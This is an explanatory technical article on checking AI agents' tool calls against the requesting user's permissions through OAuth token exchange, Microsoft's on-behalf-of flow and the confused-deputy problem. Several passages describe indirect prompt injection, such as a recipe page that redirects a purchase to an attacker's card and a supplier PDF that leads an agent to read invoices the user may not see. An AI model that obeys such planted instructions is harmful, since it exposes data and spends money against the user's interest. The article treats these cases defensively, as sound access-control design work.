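# Checking AI agents' tool calls against the permissions of the user who asked

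## What goes wrong when an agent's tool calls run under its own service identity?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use and what to pass to them. The tools are mostly ordinary functions, such as a database query, a file read or a request to an e-mail service, and developers are writing many of them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between AI applications and the servers that offer tools.

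An agent can request a private record in two ways. It can use its own account, called its service identity, whose permissions do not depend on which user set the task. Or it can use delegated rights, which it exercises for one user and which never exceed that user's own permissions. What the model can access depends heavily on whether the service holding the record checks the agent's permissions or the user's.

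Suppose a company's invoice service holds 10,000 invoices, and the accounts department uses an agent whose service account can read all of them. Ana, a clerk, has permission to read 400 of them, and this set is her entitlement. She asks the agent when invoice 212 is due, which requires reading only that invoice.

### How the model picks the record

The host, which is the program around the model, gives the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model doesn't run anything itself. It writes a tool call, which is structured text such as `get_invoice(number=212)`, and the host turns that text into a real request to the invoice service. The host then adds the service's response to the model's input, and the model continues, perhaps with another call.

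Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one such step as

`aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )`

Here aₜ is the action at step t (a tool call with its arguments, or a message to the user), f is the language model, and p is the user's prompt. Tr is the trajectory, meaning every earlier action and its result, and M is the agent's memory, which can outlast the session. The tilde means the action is sampled from a probability distribution. The model therefore generates the digits 212 the same way it generates any other text, and anything in p, Tr or M can change them.

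Some of that text comes from outsiders. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection when an agent follows instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, document or e-mail, and these lead it away from the user's task. Outside text can also influence only part of a task. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user wants ingredients for dinner. The recipe page tells the reader to pay with a particular card, and the assistant orders the food with that card. The user wanted the assistant to use the tool and make the purchase, and only one argument, the card, came from the web page.

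Ana's agent is vulnerable to the same attack. A supplier's PDF attached to invoice 212 could contain an instruction to compare its terms with invoice 7311, which is not one of Ana's 400 invoices. The agent could also request invoice 7311 without an attack. Ana may type the number by mistake or out of curiosity, or the model may misread a table. In each case the host sends the same request, `get_invoice(number=7311)`, which doesn't show where the number came from.

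Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, a paper on rival models of access control, distinguish designation (indicating which resource one means) from authority (being able to access it). In a system that keeps a list, for each resource, of who may access it, the two are necessarily supplied separately. Anyone can write down record number 7311, but a tool call gets permission to read that record from the credential that the host attaches.

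### The token behind the call

That credential is commonly an access token under OAuth 2.0, a standard that Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. OAuth replaces the practice of users giving their passwords to third-party applications, which gave those applications far more access than they needed. A user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too.

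Hardt distinguishes four roles:

- The resource owner can grant access to the data. In the example this is Ana, for the invoices open to her.
- The client is the application that wants the data, so the agent.
- The authorization server authenticates the parties and issues access tokens.
- The resource server holds the data and accepts or refuses each request. Here it is the invoice service.

An access token is a string that the client presents with a request. It either points to a record of what the holder may do or contains those details itself. For the second kind, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) standardised a signed set of named fields called claims. The `aud` claim gives the audience, the service for which the authorization server issued the token, and a resource server must reject any token whose audience does not include that server. The `scope`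 claim lists labels for classes of permitted operations, such as reading invoices. The `sub` claim gives the subject, the party whose rights the token represents.

The IETF, the standards body behind OAuth, published its current security advice in January 2025. It recommends limiting each token to one resource server, or to a small set of them if that is not feasible, and to particular resources and actions there. The resource server must check these restrictions on every request.

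An agent can get a token without any user taking part. In OAuth's client credentials grant, the application authenticates as itself and receives a token in its own name, which is the standard form of a service identity. Hardt describes the grant as typical for a client that acts on its own behalf, or that seeks access under an earlier arrangement with the authorization server. As there is no resource owner in the exchange, Bertocci recommends that `sub` identify the client application. At the invented company, the main claims would look like this:

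| Claim | Meaning | Value under the service account |
|---|---|---|
| `aud` | service for which the token is valid | the invoice service |
| `scope` | permitted class of operations | reading invoices |
| `sub` | party whose rights the token represents | the agent |
| `client_id` | application that obtained the token | the agent |

The token does not mention Ana. When the call for invoice 7311 arrives, the invoice service verifies the token's signature and expiry time, and confirms that the audience includes the service and that the scope covers reading invoices. Even if the service also looks up whether the token's subject may read this particular record, it returns the invoice, because the subject is the agent, which may read all 10,000. The service performs every check correctly, but it checks the agent's access instead of Ana's. The result would be the same for any of the 9,600 invoices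 that Ana has no right to see.

The invoice text then enters the model's input, and from there it can reach Ana's screen or the arguments of a later call. If the service builds its log from the token, the log lists the agent as the reader.

Narrowing the scope does not help as long as scopes describe classes of operations, because reading invoice 7311 belongs to the same class as reading invoice 212. Adding a `user` argument to the tool does not help either if the model fills it in, because the name "Ana" is then model output, open to the same influences as the invoice number. The user's identity has to reach the service by a route that the model cannot write to.

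### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described this fault in 1988, using a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, so the staff had given it a licence to write to files in its home directory, SYSX. The billing file, `(SYSX)BILL`, was in the same directory. A user learned its name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to the file because the compiler had the licence, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

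Hardy found that none of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse to write to everything in SYSX either, because a user with proper access might want output there. Banning only `(SYSX)BILL` would leave the other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared.

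Ana's company would have similar trouble if it put the safeguard inside the agent. A filter in the host would have to duplicate the invoice service's access rules and be updated whenever they changed. An instruction in the prompt to read only Ana's invoices is weaker still, because it makes a call for 7311 less likely but doesn't prevent it.

According to Hardy, the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and could not specify which to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority because someone who lacks that authority led it to do so. Miller and colleagues stress that all of the compiler's access was legitimate, but that it used this access for the wrong purpose.

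"Capability Myths Demolished" traces this weakness to ambient authority, which it defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user" (here, the program). When a Unix program opens a file, it gives a name and an operation but selects no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the permissions the program is running with. An agent with a single service token is in much the same position. Its host does present a credential, but it is the same one for every user and every record, so nothing ties the authority to a particular user's request.

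In one respect the agent is worse off than the compiler, because the compiler passed on the file name as the user typed it, while a model composes the record number, possibly from text that neither Ana nor the developer has seen. Surapani and colleagues observe that the party choosing the action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. They say this separation brings back the confused deputy problem.

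Siu and colleagues state the condition formally. Let R be the set of permissions, with the pair (x, y) in R when x may access y. An action that accesses a target makes the agent a confused deputy when

`(user, target) ∉ R` and `(agent, target) ∈ R`

In their example, an employee who has logged in properly asks for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query. The condition also holds when Ana is the user and invoice 7311 is the target. It does not hold for invoice 212 or the other 399 invoices Ana may read. A needless or harmful read of one of those is a different problem, and a check against her permissions will not prevent it. Siu and colleagues describe attacks, but the condition does not depend on motive, so a typing error can also satisfy it.

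Their classification of the case seems slightly off. They file the confused deputy under violations of source authorization, which they define as the requirement that instructions come from authenticated sources. But the employee in the salary example is authenticated, so that requirement is met. The query instead breaks their rule that the permission graph must allow each flow from an argument's source to its destination. The distinction matters because a company can log Ana in, confirm that the request came from her, and still give her invoice 7311 unless some component checks whether she is allowed to see it.

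Siu and colleagues also describe the failure as the agent not recognising that it should act with the user's permissions. Relying on the model to recognise this would make the access decision depend on model output again. It is better for the resource server to decide. If the call arrives under Ana's rights, the invoice service looks for the pair (Ana, 7311), does not find it, and refuses the call, whatever led the model to that number.

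Tymshare tried something close to this. It added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by declaring whether it was using its own licence or the user's. Under the user's licence, an attempt to open `(SYSX)BILL` would properly fail. Hardy was not satisfied, because some applications needed more than two authorities and files were not the only thing to protect. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise access to it. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that, for AI agents too, only combining designation with authorization removes the possibility of confused deputies.

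Delegation with OAuth tokens that carry a user's rights is closer to the change of hats. The record number still only names the record, and the agent presents a credential for Ana alongside it, obtained, for instance, by token exchange (trading one token for another). Miller and colleagues warn that a program that can tell its credentials apart may still become a confused deputy if it tries each one until a request succeeds. An agent that holds both Ana's token and a service token, and retries with the service token after Ana's is refused, would still fetch invoice 7311.

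### Why developers still choose service accounts

Agents most often run under a service account because it is easy to set up. With OAuth's client credentials grant, the agent makes one request to the authorization server and gets a token it can use for every user. To act with a particular user's rights under the authorization code grant, the application must send the user to the authorization server, wait for them to log in and approve, receive a code, and exchange it for a token. It must then store each user's token separately and renew it when it expires. A team building a first version for a few trusted colleagues may see little benefit in that work, and the service account tends to stay in place as more people start using the agent.

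Connection pooling is another reason tool calls run under a service identity. Opening a database connection takes time, so many applications open a set of them in advance under one account and reuse them across requests. Every user's queries then reach the database under the application's account. This has long been workable in conventional web applications because a programmer writes the query once and can add a condition limiting it to the logged-in user's rows. An agent's tool can get the same protection if its code adds the condition, using the user's identity from the login session. The protection is lost if the tool accepts any record number or query the model writes.

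A service identity is the right choice for a scheduled job such as going through all 10,000 of the company's invoices at night and listing the overdue ones for the finance director. No user is logged in whose token the agent could use, and the job needs the whole set. This fits the purpose that Hardt gives for client credentials. The agent should not use the same account to answer Ana's question in the morning. That mistake is easy to make because the agent already has a working token and the call for invoice 212 succeeds.

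## How does OAuth token exchange carry a user's rights to another service?

When Ana logs in to her company's accounts application, the authorization server issues an access token with Ana as its subject and the agent as its audience. The application sends this token to the agent's host with her question about invoice 212. The host can't use it to fetch the invoice, because the invoice service must reject a token issued for a different audience. The host needs another token, with Ana still as its subject but the invoice service as its audience.

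OAuth token exchange is the standard way to get a token that carries a user's rights to another service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define it in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the IETF published as RFC 8693. A client sends the authorization server a token it already holds and receives a new one. An older protocol, WS-Trust, did a similar job with XML messages, while token exchange needs only HTTP and JSON. Any party that sends the request counts as the client for that exchange, so the client can be a resource server that has received a user's token and has to call a further service. The agent's host is in roughly this position. Microsoft has its own version, the on-behalf-of flow.

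### The request

The host sends the request to the authorization server's token endpoint, the address where clients ask for tokens. For Ana's question, it could contain these values:

```
grant_type           = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token        = (Ana's token)
subject_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token          = (the agent's own token)
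actor_token_type     = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience             = invoice-service
scope                = invoices.read
requested_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
```

The standard requires only the grant type, the subject token and the subject token's type.

- `grant_type` distinguishes a token exchange from other requests to the same endpoint, such as client credentials.
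- `subject_token` represents the party on whose behalf the client is asking. The new token will normally have the same subject.
- `actor_token` represents the party that will use the new token, which here is the agent. If the host includes it, it must also include `actor_token_type`.
- `audience` gives the logical name of the service where the client intends to use the new token. A client that knows only the service's address can send it in the `resource` parameter instead, which OAuth also has for ordinary token requests.
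- `scope` lists the classes of operation the client wants.
- `requested_token_type` states what kind of token the client wants back. Without it, the authorization server chooses.

A client can list several services and several scopes, but it then requests every scope at every service. If the host listed the invoice and payment services and asked to read and approve, it would be requesting both permissions at both services. Jones and colleagues advise clients to be careful with such requests, partly because a server is more likely to refuse a very broad one.

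The language model should not write any of these values. The host can take the audience and scope from its configuration for the `get_invoice` tool, and it holds the tokens itself. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft of best practices, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) state that the model must not have access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could make it disclose them.

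The request also contains no invoice number. The host obtains one token for reading invoices as Ana, and can use it in a call for invoice 212 and then in another for invoice 7311. The exchange therefore identifies Ana as the user whose permissions the invoice service should look up when a call arrives, but it doesn't determine which records the agent may read.

### What the authorization server verifies and returns

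The authorization server must validate the subject token and the actor token, if the request includes one. Jones and colleagues say the exact criteria depend on the type of token. For a signed token like Ana's, the server normally verifies the signature against the issuer's key and checks the expiry time.

The client usually authenticates as well, with a password or a signed statement. RFC 8693 lets a deployment accept unauthenticated clients but warns that anyone who stole a token could then trade it for others. An agent's host handles many users' tokens, so skipping this check would be a poor choice. If Ana's token leaked into a log file, a thief who couldn't authenticate as the host couldn't trade it for a token for the invoice service.

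The mandatory checks don't cover whether this agent may act for this user, but the standard offers an optional claim, `may_act`, that names a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If Ana's token contains `may_act` with the agent's identifier, the authorization server can compare that identifier with the subject of the actor token, or with the authenticated client if there is no actor token.

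WSO2's *Token Exchange for AI Agents*, a guide to the company's identity server, describes a different check. The server reads the agent's identifier from the actor token and verifies that the agent is registered and active in the organisation. This stops an agent that the organisation has switched off, but it doesn't by itself establish that the agent may act for Ana.

The server returns the error `invalid_request` if a token is invalid or if its policy rules out the exchange. It returns `invalid_target` if it won't issue a token for the requested service or if the client has asked for too many services at once.

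If the exchange succeeds, the server returns the new token in a field named `access_token` and identifies what kind of token it is in `issued_token_type`. The `token_type` field specifies how the client should use the token, and the common value `Bearer` means the client can present it without further proof. `expires_in` gives the token's lifetime in seconds. The server must include `scope` if the granted scope differs from what the client requested. It will usually leave out a refresh token, which would let the agent keep renewing its access after Ana's own token had expired.

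### Ana's token before and after

Suppose the exchange takes place at 10:00. Decoded, with short names in place of full addresses, the token that the host received from Ana's application contains these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "invoice-agent",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "agent.chat invoices.read invoices.approve",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "may_act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
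}
```

`iss` is the issuer, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here comes to 11:00. The agent's own token, sent as the actor token, has `invoice-agent` as its subject and the authorization server as its audience. The server finds both tokens valid, sees that `may_act` matches the actor token's subject, and issues a token with these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
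  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1791367500,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The subject is still Ana, but the audience is now the invoice service. The scope no longer covers approving invoices, and the token expires at 10:05. The `act` claim records that a delegation has taken place and identifies the actor, the party using Ana's rights. It may contain only details of the actor's identity, so an expiry time inside it would have no meaning. A separate claim, `may_act`, permits a delegation that has not necessarily happened.

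The host now calls the invoice service with this token. A request for invoice 212 succeeds because Ana is allowed to read it. A request for invoice 7311 fails if the service checks Ana's access to that record as well as the token's scope.

A token issued to the agent alone, as in the client credentials grant, does not carry any user's rights, so the agent's own token would not have worked. Jones and colleagues note that a party acting directly on its own behalf involves neither delegation nor impersonation.

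An exchange also can't add the missing user. If the host mistakenly sent the agent's token as the *subject* token, the new token would normally have the agent as its subject, which would bring back the service account problem.

### Impersonation and delegation

If the host leaves out the actor token, the new token can have Ana as its subject and no `act` claim. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The service receiving the token treats the agent as if it were Ana, within the rights the token covers. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the agent is acting for Ana. Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

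Both kinds of token give the same result for invoice 7311, because the service looks up Ana's permissions in either case. Delegation also lets the service apply extra rules to the agent. For example, the company might let Ana approve invoices up to €5,000 herself but refuse any approval that comes through an agent. The service can't reliably apply this rule if it receives an impersonation token.

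RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to disregard any earlier actors listed inside `act`. It doesn't specify how to combine the user's permissions with the agent's, and a service could get this badly wrong. If it allowed a request whenever *either* party had access, the agent's broad permissions would open invoice 7311 to Ana again. The safe rule requires both. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, where R is the set of permissions, the service should allow access only when

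`(user, target) ∈ R` and `(agent, target) ∈ R`

A service that doesn't recognise the `act` claim will typically ignore it and treat the request as Ana's own. Delegation tokens are therefore easy to introduce, since old services keep working, but they give a company no extra control until its services read the claim.

The difference between impersonation and delegation matters more in the logs. Suppose a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF leads the agent to read 60 of the 400 invoices that Ana is allowed to see, so the service permits every read. Under impersonation, the log looks as if Ana had opened the invoices herself. Under delegation, the service can record Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor. An investigator would then know that the agent made the requests, but not whether Ana had asked for them.

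A service can sometimes still identify the agent under impersonation, because a token can also contain `client_id`, which identifies the client that requested it. If the company has registered the invoice agent as a separate client, the service can log that identifier. If several agents share one application, `client_id` may identify only the application. The authorization server may keep a record of the exchange, but someone would have to match it with the invoice service's log.

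A company may still have good reasons to choose impersonation. In the main example in RFC 8693, a front-end service receives a user's token and exchanges it, without an actor token, for one that a back-end service will accept. If both services belong to the same application and the front end only relays what the user clicked, naming the front end as an actor adds little. Older services may also have no field in their logs for a second party. Under the standard, tokens should contain only necessary data, so a company may not want to reveal its internal systems to an outside service.

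These reasons are weaker for an AI agent, and the extra token seems worth the trouble. The agent selects records and writes arguments that the user may never see, so "Ana did this" often describes the request inaccurately.

### What each deployment has to decide

RFC 8693 standardises the messages and several claims but not who trusts whom, so two deployments could both follow it and give an agent very different powers.

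#### Who may exchange which token

`may_act` is optional, and the standard doesn't specify how an authorization server should decide whether one party may represent another. A later draft on describing actors in tokens, available in the IETF's archive, also leaves this decision to each deployment.

In March 2026, members of the OAuth working group's mailing list disagreed about whether that was enough. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for the authorization server, and doubted that one piece of guidance could fit every case. Chiradeep (2026) accepted this for complicated cases but replied that implementers can assess only the risks they know about. A mid-sized software team building on RFC 8693 probably wouldn't discover the attacks alone, so Chiradeep wanted the specifications to name them. Some of those attacks arise only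 when one agent hands work to another.

Chiradeep also wanted specifications to recommend a simpler check of whether the party presenting a token belongs to that token's audience. For example, Ana's original token has the invoice agent as its audience. If a travel-booking service obtained the token and tried to exchange it, the check would show the authorization server that the token was not intended for that service. Lombardo is right that large systems complicate the comparison, for instance when one agent runs as many instances with different identifiers, but a recommendation would already allow exceptions.

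#### Whether the scope must shrink

In Ana's exchange, the scope went from three labels to one, but RFC 8693 doesn't require narrowing the scope. It mentions that a new token might have a narrower scope, and suggests using scope and short lifetimes to limit abuse. In both examples in its appendix, the new token has the same scope as the old one.

Requiring the new scope to be a subset of the old one would be awkward, because each service defines its own scopes. Ana's first token might contain only `agent.chat`, which the invoice service doesn't use. The authorization server would then have to decide whether a user of the chat agent may also get `invoices.read`. If its rules are too permissive, the agent receives a scope that Ana never approved, though a service that checks each record against her permissions will still refuse access to records she isn't allowed to see.

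#### How long the new token lasts

The authorization server treats an exchange as a single event and doesn't link the two tokens afterwards. If an administrator revokes Ana's token at 10:01, the invoice token may keep working until 10:05 unless the deployment has a way to pass on the revocation. The new token lasts 60 seconds in the RFC's main example but an hour in the appendix's delegation example. The hour-long token expires 3,550 seconds after the user's original token, so the actor could keep using the user's rights for almost an hour after the original expires. The shorter lifetime is better for a tool call that takes a few seconds.

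#### How the user agreed to this agent

The client and the authorization server complete the exchange without showing Ana a screen. WSO2 presents this as an advantage because the agent can join work the user has already authorised without redirecting her or asking her anything new. But Ana may only have logged in to the accounts application, which doesn't show that she agreed to let an agent use her rights or knew which agent it was.

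`may_act` could record the user's agreement, but it could equally be an administrator's decision that she never heard about. In a company this may be acceptable, since the employer owns the invoices and decides who handles them. The user's own approval matters much more for her private mail or bank account.

### A draft that asks the user about a named agent

In their draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) propose a way to obtain that approval. They object that token exchange has no built-in way to ask for the user's consent through the browser, and that RFC 8693 doesn't specify how the client should get the subject token. They therefore extend the authorization code grant, which already includes the user's approval.

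The draft separates the client, which is the application that Ana opened, from the actor, which is the agent. In her case the flow would run like this:

1. The agent gives the accounts application its identifier. The application tries to fetch the invoice, and the invoice service refuses because the request lacks a valid token or a sufficient scope.
2. The application sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. Besides the usual parameters, the request contains `requested_actor=invoice-agent`.
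3. Ana logs in and sees a screen that names the application, the agent and the requested scopes. If she approves, the server sends the application a short-lived code, which it ties to Ana, the application and the invoice agent.
4. The application returns the code together with the agent's own token in the `actor_token` parameter. The server verifies that this token's subject is the agent Ana approved.
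5. The server issues an access token with Ana in `sub` and the agent in `act`.

If a different agent in the same application tried to use the code, the comparison in the fourth step would fail. The draft also requires PKCE, an OAuth safeguard that prevents someone who intercepts the code from redeeming it. These tokens must include `act`, so the flow always produces delegation.

The text's consent rules are weaker than its purpose suggests. Its overview includes the approval screen as a normal step, but under the detailed rules the authorization server "MAY" display one, and that screen "SHOULD" name the agent. A server could skip the screen and issue a code for the requested agent without breaking those rules. It might have a legitimate reason to skip it, such as an approval Ana gave last week. Still, a token from this flow proves that the application named the agent in its request, but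 doesn't by itself prove that Ana saw the name.

The draft is not a standard and is not currently moving towards becoming one. Senarath (2025) wrote the first version in May, with a parameter called `requested_agent` and a new grant type. The version that Senarath and Dissanayaka posted on 25 August 2025 reuses the ordinary authorization code grant, so existing servers have less to add. It expired on 26 February 2026, and no newer version had followed by late July. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so the expiry doesn't mean the IETF rejected the idea. The day after it expired, Dissanayaka was discussing improvements on the mailing list. Chiradeep thought the draft handled a single delegation from user to agent well, but noted that it didn't yet cover `may_act` or longer chains.

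A revised version would compete with many other proposals. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group in June that it had received 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. He had used an AI model, Claude, to find them, and seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation. One of the group's chairs said that existing working group documents would take priority, and that new proposals needed discussion on the mailing list and people willing to deploy them. Fletcher believed that representing agents would take more than `sub` and an actor's `sub`. Another proposal, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* by Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), combines several OAuth extensions and includes evidence of the user's consent.

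A more basic objection is that OAuth may not need a separate parameter for agents. Commenting on a different proposal, Warren (2026) argued that an agent is simply an OAuth client, so the client identifier already shows which agent is making a request. Kasselman and colleagues also treat the agent as the client and build on existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article on that work's origins, calls the problem an "assembly gap" in which the necessary standards exist but nobody has put them together. This approach has more institutional support so far. The IETF's working group on identities for running software adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 a working group document had replaced it.

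The objection is convincing for Ana's company. If the company registers the invoice agent as a client, the ordinary OAuth approval screen can already show the agent's name, and the authorization server can tie the code to that agent. `requested_actor` becomes useful when one application offers many agents, perhaps from different suppliers, under a single client registration. Without it, Ana would know very little about which of the application's agents was going to use her rights when she approved the application.

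## How does Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow work when the caller is an agent?

A company that uses Entra ID, Microsoft's login and identity service, can give each of its AI agents its own client identifier. The agent then gets a user's rights through the on-behalf-of flow, which ordinary web services also use. The agent version adds one more token, so it is easier to understand after the version for web services.

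### The flow between ordinary services

Suppose Ana's company keeps its supplier contracts as files in Microsoft 365, and programs read them through Microsoft Graph, the API for data in that suite. The company has a reporting service with no AI in it, which Ana uses through an application in her browser. For a case like this, Microsoft describes the following steps:

1. Ana logs in to the application, which receives a token with the reporting service as its audience. The application sends this token to the service with her request.
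2. The reporting service authenticates to Entra ID, presents Ana's token and requests a token for Graph.
3. Entra ID validates the service's credentials and Ana's token, then issues a new token with Graph as its audience.
4. The reporting service calls Graph with the new token and returns the contract to the application.

The reporting service's request to Entra ID has six parameters, all mandatory:

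```
grant_type          = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
client_id           = reporting-service
client_secret       = (the service's password)
assertion           = (Ana's token)
scope               = https://graph.microsoft.com/Files.Read.All
requested_token_use = on_behalf_of
```

A service that authenticates with a certificate sends a signed statement instead of `client_secret`. The token in `assertion` must have the requesting service as its audience. If the browser application sent the reporting service a token meant for Graph, the service couldn't exchange it and should reject it. Chiradeep wanted the OAuth specifications to recommend this audience check, and Microsoft requires it.

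As the developer damienbod (2025), in *ASP.NET Core delegated Microsoft OBO access token management (Entra only)*, puts it, the flow works much like part of the token exchange standard but isn't itself a standard. The `jwt-bearer` grant type does come from one, RFC 7523, and a draft in the IETF's archive notes that this grant lets a client get a token without the user's direct approval at the authorization server. The differences from RFC 8693 are mostly in where each piece of information goes:

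| Information | RFC 8693 | Microsoft's flow |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | `token-exchange` grant | `jwt-bearer` grant plus `requested_token_use` |
| User's token | `subject_token` and its type | `assertion` |
| Party that will use the new token | optional `actor_token`, or the client | the client |
| Target service | `audience` or `resource` | part of `scope` |

A client written for RFC 8693 has to translate its request before sending it to Entra ID, but this isn't much work. Tyk's API gateway, for example, uses the same audience and scope settings for both kinds of provider and writes the request in the form each one expects.

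Entra ID may also reject the exchange because of the company's login rules. If Graph requires a second login factor that Ana hasn't provided, Entra ID returns the error `interaction_required` to the reporting service. The service has no user interface, so it must pass the error to the browser application, which sends Ana to log in again.

### Delegated and application permissions

`Files.Read.All` in the request above is what Microsoft calls a delegated permission. It lets an application act for a user and access only data that the user can access. An application permission, also called an app role, works without a logged-in user and covers all the data that the permission describes. `Files.Read.All` exists in both forms, so its name alone doesn't show how much an application can read.

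With delegated access, two separate limits apply. An administrator or user grants the application certain kinds of operation, while the company's access rules determine what the user may do. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the effective permission as the intersection of the two. For reading files, this comes to

`files covered by the application's permission ∩ files the user may open`

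Suppose the company has 50,000 files in Microsoft 365. Ana may open 1,200 of them, and the finance director may open 30,000.

| Permission the application holds | Logged-in user | Files it can read |
|---|---|---|
| `Files.Read.All`, delegated | Ana | 1,200 |
| `Files.Read.All`, delegated | finance director | 30,000 |
| Delegated permission for calendars only | Ana | 0 |
| `Files.Read.All`, application | none | 50,000 |

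In the delegated form, "All" therefore means all the files the user can open. If Ana asks for a contract in a folder that only the directors can see, Graph denies the request, even though the application's permission has "All" in its name.

The new token doesn't list those 1,200 files, so Graph looks up Ana's access when it receives a request for a file. If the company's own invoice service accepted Entra ID tokens, the company would have to program that lookup itself.

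The flow also keeps a service's own authority separate from the user's. According to Microsoft, an on-behalf-of request uses only delegated scopes, never application roles, so that users can't gain access they shouldn't have. The reporting service might hold `Files.Read.All` as both a delegated scope and an application role, because it also produces a nightly summary of all 50,000 files. The token it gets for Ana would still let it read only her 1,200 files. The compiler at Tymshare lacked this separation when it overwrote the billing file.

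### Blueprints and agent identities

Microsoft's system for agents, Entra Agent ID, had its general release on 1 May 2026, according to *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Entra Agent ID divides what would normally be one application account into two main parts. The agent identity blueprint is a template for a group of agents and holds the credentials, such as a certificate. Each agent identity is a child of a blueprint and has its own identifier and permissions, but no credentials of its own.

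Ana's company might create a blueprint called `accounts-blueprint` with two children, `invoice-agent` and `expenses-agent`. It could add a third agent by creating another child, without storing another secret. But someone who stole the blueprint's credentials could authenticate as any of its children. Microsoft therefore recommends one blueprint for each group of agents that already share secrets, a file system and a network, since a break-in would probably affect all of them anyway. It also recommends a separate agent identity for each agent so that people reading the logs can tell them apart.

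### From Ana's token to the agent's token

Ana now asks the invoice agent whether invoice 212 matches the payment terms in the supplier's contract. The agent's host needs two input tokens to read the contract as Ana. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* labels them Tc and T1. Tc represents Ana, and T1 shows that the blueprint has authorised this child to make the request.

The accounts application has its own registration in Entra ID. When Ana logs in, the application obtains Tc, a token with the *blueprint* as its audience, and sends it to the host.

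The host obtains T1 by authenticating as the blueprint:

```
client_id        = accounts-blueprint
scope            = api://AzureADTokenExchange/.default
fmi_path         = invoice-agent
client_assertion = (the blueprint's credential)
grant_type       = client_credentials
```

`fmi_path` identifies the child for which the host is requesting the token. Microsoft prefers the blueprint's credential to be a managed identity, which is an account in Azure, its cloud platform. Azure stores and replaces the account's secrets automatically, so developers never handle them.

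The host then makes the on-behalf-of request as the child identity:

```
client_id             = invoice-agent
client_assertion_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
client_assertion      = (T1)
assertion             = (Tc)
scope                 = https://graph.microsoft.com/Files.Read.All
grant_type            = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
requested_token_use   = on_behalf_of
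```

This is nearly the same request as the reporting service's, with T1 in place of a password. The difference is that Tc has the blueprint as its audience while the client is now `invoice-agent`, which would break the ordinary rule that the two must match. T1 connects them. Before issuing the new token, Entra ID verifies that:

- Tc has the blueprint as its audience. If it has Graph or another service instead, Entra ID returns the error `AADSTS50013`.
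- T1 has Entra ID's own token exchange resource as its audience.
- T1's `azp` claim, which identifies the client that obtained it, contains the blueprint's identifier.
- T1's `sub` claim resolves to the child identity that is making the request.

An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation gave the blueprint as T1's audience. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow*, on the change-tracking site Entra Diff, shows the correction. The corrected version matches what Vasilevitzky and Elkabas found when they ran the flow in a test organisation for the security company Semperis. The T1 they decoded had the token exchange resource in `aud` and the blueprint in `azp`.

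Tc doesn't specify which child may use it, so the company has to rely on the host to select the right one. The host could have put `expenses-agent` in both requests and, if that agent had the necessary permission, obtained a token to read Ana's files. In Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft, by contrast, the authorization server ties Ana's approval to one named agent.

Microsoft advises developers to use its libraries for this because the requests are easy to get wrong. The sample code in its *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* performs both exchanges with a single function call. Teams should change two things before copying it. The sample requests the scope `.default`, which stands for every permission the application has at that service. A named scope would at least show what the tool needs. The sample also returns the new token to the calling application, presumably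 to show developers that the exchange worked. But in its general guidance on the flow, Microsoft warns against sending such a token anywhere except to its intended audience, partly because others could intercept it.

### The claims in the new token

With short names in place of the real identifiers, the main claims in the token for Ana's question would be:

```
{
  "aud": "https://graph.microsoft.com",
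  "appid": "invoice-agent",
  "oid": "ana",
  "idtyp": "user",
  "scp": "Files.Read.All"
}
```

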